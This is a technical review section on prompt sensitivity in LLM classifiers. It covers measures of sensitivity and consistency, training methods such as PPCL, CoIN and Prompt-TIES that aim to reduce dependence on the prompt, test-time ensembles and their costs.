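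Part of the interaction may be noise, because some models answer differently when they get the same prompt twice. Running every prompt at least twice separates this noise from the real interaction. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and counted everything except the item part as prompt sensitivity, so they call their measure an upper bound. On this grid, it would be 0.15/0.21, or 71%. On real benchmarks, it was about half for most open models and above 25% for the commercial ones.

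Such percentages depend heavily on what a study varies. Romanou and colleagues attribute over half of the variance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, to changes in the prompt, while Messing attributes 2.7% to prompts. Messing used four ordinary wording variants, with accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, whereas Romanou and colleagues included typos and split words.

The two figures also describe different things, because Messing splits the uncertainty in the average accuracy rather than the variance of single answers. Averaging divides the item variance by the number of items, the prompt variance by the number of prompts, and the interaction variance by the product of the two. If the variance components from the grid held for 1,000 reviews and four prompts, the interaction would be the largest part of the variance in single answers but would add only 0.14/4,000 = 0.000035 to the variance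 of the average, compared with 0.01/4 = 0.0025 from the prompt.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that the template explained more of the variation in raw next-token scores than the question did in every model it tested except two small versions of GPT-2. But a template can change the scores a lot without changing which label scores highest.

### Sensitivity without labels

Flip rates compare two prompts at a time. For larger sets, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define a measure for each item. They first average the model's predicted probabilities over *Q* rewordings *ρ*₁, …, *ρ*_Q of the prompt:

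*p*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*Q*) Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *ρᵢ*).

The sensitivity of item *x* is the normalised entropy of this average,

*S*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) ln *p*(*y* | *x*) / ln *C*,

where the sum runs over the *C* classes. It is 0 if the model gives the same answer under every rewording and 1 if its answers are spread evenly over the classes. With two classes, an item that gets "yes" from nine prompts in ten has a sensitivity of 0.47. In the grid, reviews 3, 4 and 5 each have a sensitivity of 1 and the other two have 0, so the average is 0.6.

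A developer can calculate this sensitivity without correct labels, and so use it to find doubtful items in unlabelled data. The calculation does need definite answers, because if the tester uses the model's probabilities, an item that gets 50% "yes" under every prompt also scores 1, even though the prompt made no difference.

Their other measure, consistency, compares two items *x* and *x*′ of the same class:

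1 − ½ Σ |*p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x*′)|.

If the model answers "yes" for one positive review under every prompt and for another under half of them, their consistency is 0.5. High consistency doesn't necessarily mean that rewordings cause similar mistakes across the class, although Errica and colleagues suggest that it does in a model with some sensitivity. If reviews 3 and 4 in the grid are both positive, each gets "yes" under half of the prompts, so their consistency is the maximum of 1, but every prompt that works for one fails for the other. Consistency misses this difference because it averages over the prompts before comparing the reviews.

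*What Did I Do Wrong?* tested four untuned models on classifying texts from five datasets, using 30 rewordings of each task description. Among cases with sensitivity of at least 0.05, the two measures were practically uncorrelated (−0.03), so they capture different things. When the prompt included an example of each class, Llama 3 had a low average sensitivity on one set of questions, but a fair number of individual questions remained very sensitive.

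Neither measure can replace accuracy, since a classifier that answers "yes" to everything has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1.

### Reading the results together

Each test leaves at least one other explanation open, and often another test can rule it out.

| Pattern | Likely reading | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| The gain over the baseline holds for near and distant prompts | What the classifier learned doesn't depend on the exact prompt | Whether it reads the prompt at all, using a changed-task prompt |
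| The gain shrinks as prompts get more distant | The classifier depends on the training wording | Whether the distant prompts leave out information |
| The gain disappears only when one feature changes | The classifier depends on that feature, for example the chat markers | Whether changing that feature alone has the same effect |
| Classifier and baseline lose about the same | The new prompts are bad for any model | Whether both have fallen to the level of guessing |
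| Changes in content matter much less in the new format | The learned judgement is format-bound | Whether the rewriting altered the content |
| All scores move by the same amount in the new format | The threshold has shifted | Whether accuracy returns with a new threshold |
| Accuracy is far below chance after a format cue reverses | The model learned the cue | Whether it also fails when the cue is absent |
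| The old meanings persist after the label words trade places | The judgement is intact but the answer mapping is fixed | Whether the baseline can follow the new mapping |
| The classifier recovers with a few examples and the baseline doesn't | The knowledge of the task survived | Whether examples from another task also restore it |
| Both recover equally fast | The retraining may have taught the task | Whether the classifier leads with fewer examples |
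| Accuracy is equal but many answers flip | Particular prompts suit particular items | How many answers flip when the same prompt runs twice |

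## Can training make a classifier less dependent on its prompt?

Training can make a classifier less dependent on its prompt, especially for the wordings used in training, but no method has worked on every model. A developer can train the model on many prompts, penalise it when its answer changes with the prompt, or combine its answers to several prompts without changing its weights.

### Training on many wordings

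When the training data contains several prompts for the same task, the developer averages the usual loss, −log P(*y* | *p*(*x*)), over the prompts as well as the items. A rule that works with only one prompt then has a high loss on the others.

In *PAFT* (2025), short for prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, language models write a set of candidate prompts, and the training program draws from the set at random. The paper used 400 training prompts and 50 unseen test prompts, and reports that fine-tuning with a fixed prompt led to severe performance losses on unseen prompts. Choi, by contrast, found that training with a single instruction made two small models less sensitive to wording. These findings may be compatible, because a model can be less sensitive to wording than it was before fine-tuning and still much more sensitive than one trained on hundreds of prompts.

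Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets, using several human-written templates for most datasets, and compared this with training on one template per dataset. The measure of robustness is the variance of an item's score across templates, averaged over the items that the model gets right with at least one template. Items it always gets wrong are excluded because they would otherwise count as stable.

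Training on many templates reduced this variance by 32 to 76%, depending on the model, when the test used new items from the training tasks and templates from the training data. On 11 datasets from tasks that were absent from training, the effect ranged from a 14% reduction to a 3% increase. Neither test covered a familiar task with a newly worded prompt, which is the case that matters most to a classifier's developer.

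The many-template runs also had more training steps, since every item appeared once with each template. Sadrieh reports that longer training didn't help in initial tests, so the extra steps probably don't explain the gains. Adding templates helped less as their number grew. Choosing one good template could not replace training on many, and the best template for one model was the best for another on only about 30% of datasets.

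### Penalising different answers

Even when a model trains on many prompts, the ordinary loss scores each answer separately. Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), a method from 2024, also compares the answers with each other. For two versions *x*₁ and *x*₂ of the same example with the correct label *y*, the loss is

−log P(*y* | *x*₁) − log P(*y* | *x*₂) + *β* · JS(*P*₁, *P*₂),

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the model's output distributions and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

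JS(*P*₁, *P*₂) = ½ KL(*P*₁ ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*P*₂ ‖ *M*),

where *M* is the average of the two distributions and KL(*P* ‖ *M*) = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*). If one prompt gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the other 50%, the divergence is 0.10. If the other gives it 10%, the divergence is 0.37. The penalty is zero whenever the two distributions agree, even if both favour the wrong label, so only the first two terms teach the task.

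CoIN, short for contrastive instruction tuning and also from 2024, compares the model's internal vectors instead. Let *h* be the vector for an item under one prompt, *h*⁺ the vector for the same item under another prompt, and each *h*⁻ a vector for a different item with a different label. The added loss is

−log [ e^(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/*τ*) / (e^(sim(*h*, *h*⁺)/*τ*) + Σ e^(sim(*h*, *h*⁻)/*τ*)) ],

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and *τ* is a constant, set to 0.05. With two negative examples, the loss is 0.24 if the similarities are 0.9 for the matching pair and 0.8 for the others. If the others fall to 0.5, the loss is almost zero.

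In Sadrieh's comparison, neither method reliably beat plain training on shuffled templates. On the Llama models, PPCL produced the most similar output distributions for the training tasks, but it had no such advantage on new tasks.

CoIN had a different problem because its loss uses the vector at the last token of the correct answer, which the training program supplies. The matching pair shares a label and the negative examples have other labels, so a classifier could satisfy the loss with a vector that encodes only the label word it was just given. That vector would not help it choose the label. Sadrieh found that CoIN separated the vectors much better at that token than at the end of the prompt, where the model has to choose. Moving the loss to the end of the prompt produced the intended separation there, but the models' scores fell by 0.4 and 4.4 points. Similar vectors may therefore accompany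 robustness without causing it.

These results cover one version of each method, with limited tuning, so they don't rule out better versions.

### When wordings pull the weights in different directions

Picking a better prompt can't fix every item if different items need different prompts. To measure this, Sadrieh calculates two gaps for each dataset. The local span is the gap between an item's best and worst score across templates, averaged over items. The global span is the gap between the best and worst template's average score. The interaction fraction is

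1 − global span / local span.

In the grid of five reviews and four prompts from the previous section, the local span is 0.6 and the global span is 0.2, so the fraction is 67%. The 54% average reported earlier comes from this measure. The fraction exceeded 70% on natural language inference with deliberately difficult examples and on judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. It was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, where a few templates worked badly for nearly every item. The measure is strict because, with right-or-wrong scores, an item counts as fully unstable even if only one template in fifteen changes the result.

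Sadrieh then looked at the gradients, the lists of numbers that specify how training should change each parameter. Each template produces its own gradient for the same items. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their length by about a fifth.

Conflict on 57% of parameters doesn't by itself prove that averaging is harmful. If five templates pushed each parameter up or down at random, at least two would disagree on 94% of them. The gradients also pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. Some of the changes that averaging removes may suit only one wording, and a developer would be glad to lose those.

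The proposed remedy, Prompt-TIES, replaces the average with a merge in three steps:

1. Set the smallest 20% of each template's gradient to zero.
2. For each parameter, find the direction with the larger total push.
3. Average only the templates that push in that direction.

Suppose four templates give one parameter gradients of 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The ordinary average is 0.1. If Prompt-TIES sets none of these values to zero, it excludes the two negative ones and averages the other two to get 0.35. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops 20% of the values at random in the first step and scales up the rest.

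The table gives results on the unseen tasks. Each cell gives the average score out of 100, which measures how much of the written answer overlaps with the correct one, followed by the variance across templates. The single-template row averages three runs, each with a different template.

| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 48.2 / 0.128 | 63.4 / 0.036 | 51.7 / 0.136 | 53.6 / 0.032 |
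| Many templates, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| All templates of an item in one batch | 50.4 / 0.119 | 64.0 / 0.034 | 54.7 / 0.111 | 56.1 / 0.034 |
| PPCL | 52.1 / 0.124 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| CoIN | 51.0 / 0.119 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 55.0 / 0.034 |
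| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 / 0.063 | 63.7 / 0.029 | 54.0 / 0.056 | 54.6 / 0.033 |

Shuffled templates raised the average score on all four models, by 2.4 to 6.3 points, but reduced the variance only slightly or not at all. PPCL had the lowest variance of any method on the larger Llama model and the highest on both Qwen models. CoIN raised scores on every model but reduced the variance only modestly.

Merging the gradients nearly halved the variance on the two small models, compared with putting all of an item's templates in one batch. Sadrieh trained all the weights of those models but used LoRA for the two 8B models, where the advantage mostly disappeared. Sadrieh suggests that merging LoRA updates number by number doesn't work because the updates don't share a coordinate system. But the 8B models are also larger, so the comparison doesn't establish that LoRA is the cause.

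The forced-choice result matters more for a classifier, and there Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by only 11% on the small Llama model and 2% on the small Qwen model. Sadrieh argues that forced choice hides sensitivity and that capable models soon approach its ceiling. The first point is fair for a system that writes its answers, but the second is harder to accept because average forced-choice accuracy was below 60% for every model. The overlap score also gives partial credit, so its variance can fall without the chosen answer becoming more stable.

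The thesis reports a manual inspection of answers on six examples. A small model trained with shuffled templates kept changing its answer on all six, while the Prompt-TIES version gave the same answer under every template on four of them. But these were the six examples on which the first model varied most, so almost any other model would look steadier on them.

### Learning from the majority answer

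A developer without labels can use the model's own answers as training labels. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, give the model each item under *V* different prompts and take the answer that more than half of them produce. If no answer has a majority, they skip the item. Otherwise, they train the model to give the majority answer *ĉ* under every prompt, with the loss

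(*λ*/*V*) Σ −log P(*ĉ* | *pᵥ*(*x*)),

where *λ* is a weight and the sum runs over the prompts.

What they add depends on how the vote went:

- If all the prompts agree and the model is confident, a Jensen–Shannon penalty draws their output distributions closer together.
- If they disagree or the model is less sure, the method picks the prompts that support the majority answer most confidently. It keeps those close together and pulls the distributions for the remaining prompts towards their average.

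An earlier method, swarm distillation, pulls the predictions from all prompts towards each other, including those from bad prompts. Pulling predictions only towards the confident majority is meant to avoid this weakness.

They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen prompts give an item the same label. If eight prompts in ten give "yes" and two give "no", agreement is 64%. On 11 datasets, their method raised the average agreement of Qwen2.5-3B by 11.6 points and its average F1 by 8.9, while the standard deviation of F1 across prompts fell by 3.3. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

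| Dataset | F1 before | F1 after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 35.4 | 70.3 | 50.9 | 77.0 |
| ANLI, round 1 (inference) | 39.2 | 58.4 | 52.3 | 78.9 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 85.4 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 97.3 |
| CB (inference) | 31.7 | 31.8 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| WiC (word senses) | 11.5 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 |

On WiC, the model became more consistent but slightly worse. The majority answer was least reliable on WiC, CB and WSC, and training on wrong answers can't be expected to help a model. A second model, Llama-3.2-3B, improved in F1 on 9 of the 11 datasets.

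Most of the benefit came from the part of the loss that trains on majority answers, which alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. The additional penalties added about half a point of F1 and did not improve average agreement.

Hejabi and colleagues also tested familiar tasks with new wordings, which the thesis didn't cover. Using four inference datasets, they trained on five or ten prompts and tested on five others. Agreement and performance on the unseen prompts generally improved with more training prompts, although results on one dataset were slightly worse with ten than with five. They scored answers by forced choice, so better answer formatting can't explain the improvement.

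Both models were general chat models that had not been fine-tuned for a single task. If a classifier gets 92% right with its training prompt and about 60% with four others, the majority answer across all five could easily be less accurate than the answer from the training prompt alone. It would probably be better to label some texts with the training prompt and then train the classifier to give the same answers under the other prompts.

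### Paraphrasing the text being judged

The wording of the item being classified can also vary. A guard model, which is a safety classifier such as Llama Guard, should judge "Here is how to open the lock" and "You can open the lock like this" alike. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found large fluctuations in safety scores when they paraphrased the judged text without changing its meaning. They changed the item, not the instruction, so their result isn't direct evidence about whether a guard model tolerates a new template.

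Their training method uses no labels. It combines the model's scores for a set of paraphrases into one target and trains the model to give every paraphrase that score. Across six open guard models, this reduced the variability by about 58% and raised benchmark accuracy by about 2.5% on average. The improvement carried over to writing styles absent from training. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, improved by up to 40%.

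Using the mean or median of the scores as the training target could make the models less safe. Suppose a guard model gives five paraphrases of a harmful reply unsafe scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is 0.46 and the median is 0.3, so with a threshold of 0.5, either target would teach the model to pass all five, including the two it had caught. Pinneri and Louizos use a target that accounts for such skewed scores.

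### Combining several prompts at test time

A template ensemble leaves the model unchanged. It runs each item through *N* prompts and chooses the label with the highest average probability:

*ŷ* = argmax (1/*N*) Σ P(*y* | *pᵢ*(*x*)).

One bad prompt can lower the average enough to change the answer. If four prompts give "yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55 and a fifth gives 0.01, the average is 0.47 and the answer becomes "no", although a majority vote would still give "yes".

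Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared five ways to reduce sensitivity to format, using eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The 52 tasks were classification and multiple-choice tasks, and the formats differed in details such as capital letters, separators and the numbering of options. The reference point was the untuned model with two worked examples in the prompt. For each model, they tested whether a method significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across ten formats:

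| Method | Models with a smaller spread | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher on all eight |
| Template ensemble | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| LoRA on varied formats | 1 of 8, with a larger spread on another | Much higher |

A fourth method, sensitivity-aware decoding, replaces random words in the input and penalises answers whose probabilities vary as a result. It ranked last by Matthews correlation, a performance measure that treats all classes alike. The fifth method, LoRA with the PPCL penalty, had a larger spread and lower accuracy than LoRA on varied formats alone. This result and Sadrieh's are a fairly strong reason to try training on varied formats alone before adding a consistency penalty.

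The LoRA result is weaker evidence against varied training than it seems. Seleznyov and colleagues compared the tuned model with an untuned one given worked examples, and found the two about equally sensitive to format. They didn't fine-tune a model on a single format, which might have been much more sensitive than either.

They also changed the data to see which gains would persist. When one class made up 90% of the items, batch calibration lost the most, as expected from its weakness on unbalanced data. It fell from second to third in the ranking by Matthews correlation, behind the plain prompt with examples. LoRA stayed first, though its performance also dropped. New combinations of familiar format details hardly affected LoRA, but its accuracy fell below that of the plain prompt when the training examples came from an unrelated dataset.

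The scoring method also had a large effect, with forced choice less sensitive to format than free generation for all eight models. For Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation across formats was 16 points with free generation and 1.5 with forced choice. A developer whose classifier writes its answers could therefore try reading the label from the model's probabilities before retraining it.

Larger models were steadier. On 10 of the 52 tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which were among the leading models of early 2025:

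| Model and method | Accuracy | Average spread, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V3, majority vote | 74.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1, majority vote | 62.5% | 1.8 |

On some individual tasks, the two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points. Majority voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases, and accuracy didn't fall. The accuracy result is at least as important, because a vote over several formats would normally vary less than the answer to a single format. GPT-4.1 was steadier than DeepSeek V3 but much less accurate.

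### What the methods cost

Most of these methods cost something once, during training. An ensemble costs more every time someone uses it.

| Method | Extra work in training | Extra work for each item in use |
|---|---|---|
| Many wordings | Writing prompts, and more steps if every item appears with every prompt | None |
| PPCL or CoIN | Several versions of an item in each batch, and a penalty to tune | None |
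| Gradient merging | Storing a separate gradient for each prompt | None |
| Majority answers | Running every item under every prompt, but no labelling | None |
| Template ensemble | None | One run per prompt |
| Batch calibration | None | Almost none |

Using an ensemble of five prompts to classify a million messages a day requires four million additional runs daily. Gradient merging mainly requires extra memory during training. For a model with a billion weights, storing five gradients at two bytes per number takes 10 gigabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for one gradient.

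A developer who controls the software around a classifier can keep the training prompt unchanged and check that every input contains it, which takes less work than training for robustness. An ensemble could make such a classifier worse by mixing its answers to the training prompt with worse answers to prompts it never saw. Training for robustness is more useful when other people will write the prompts or the developer expects the template to change.

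### Will the classifier still follow a new question?

Training on many rewordings of one question could worsen the sticking that Martin and Roger found, because the correct label still never depends on which question is in the prompt. PPCL doesn't prevent this, since its penalty is zero for a model that ignores its prompt. CoIN's negative examples don't prevent it either, because they always change the item and never change only the question.

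None of the studies in this section gave a classifier trained this way a prompt for a different task, so the size of the risk is unknown. Sadrieh's models became better at new tasks after training on many templates, which is somewhat reassuring. But they had learned from 48 datasets, where ignoring the prompt would have caused errors. A classifier trained only on film reviews can ignore the prompt during training and still label the reviews correctly.

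The natural remedy is to include the same items with different questions. For a restaurant review that complains about cold soup, the training data could contain:

| Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| "Is this review positive?" | no |
| "Did the reviewer like the restaurant?" | no |
| "Is this review about food?" | yes |

A model that ignores the prompt will get at least one of these wrong. Llama Guard's training examples with deleted categories work similarly. Martin and Roger's general instruction data also reduced sticking. A consistency penalty should apply only to prompts with the same correct answer, so Sadrieh had to sort the templates by expected answer before using PPCL and CoIN.

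A developer may sometimes want the model's behaviour to depend on the prompt. Fine-tuning a chat model, even on harmless data, can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. To reduce this effect, Lyu and colleagues (2024) recommended fine-tuning without a safety message and adding one only at test time, which preserved much of the original model's safe behaviour. A plausible explanation is that the effects of fine-tuning were partly tied to the training prompt, so the unfamiliar safety message brought back more of the earlier behaviour. If so, training the model to behave the same way under every prompt could remove that protection.
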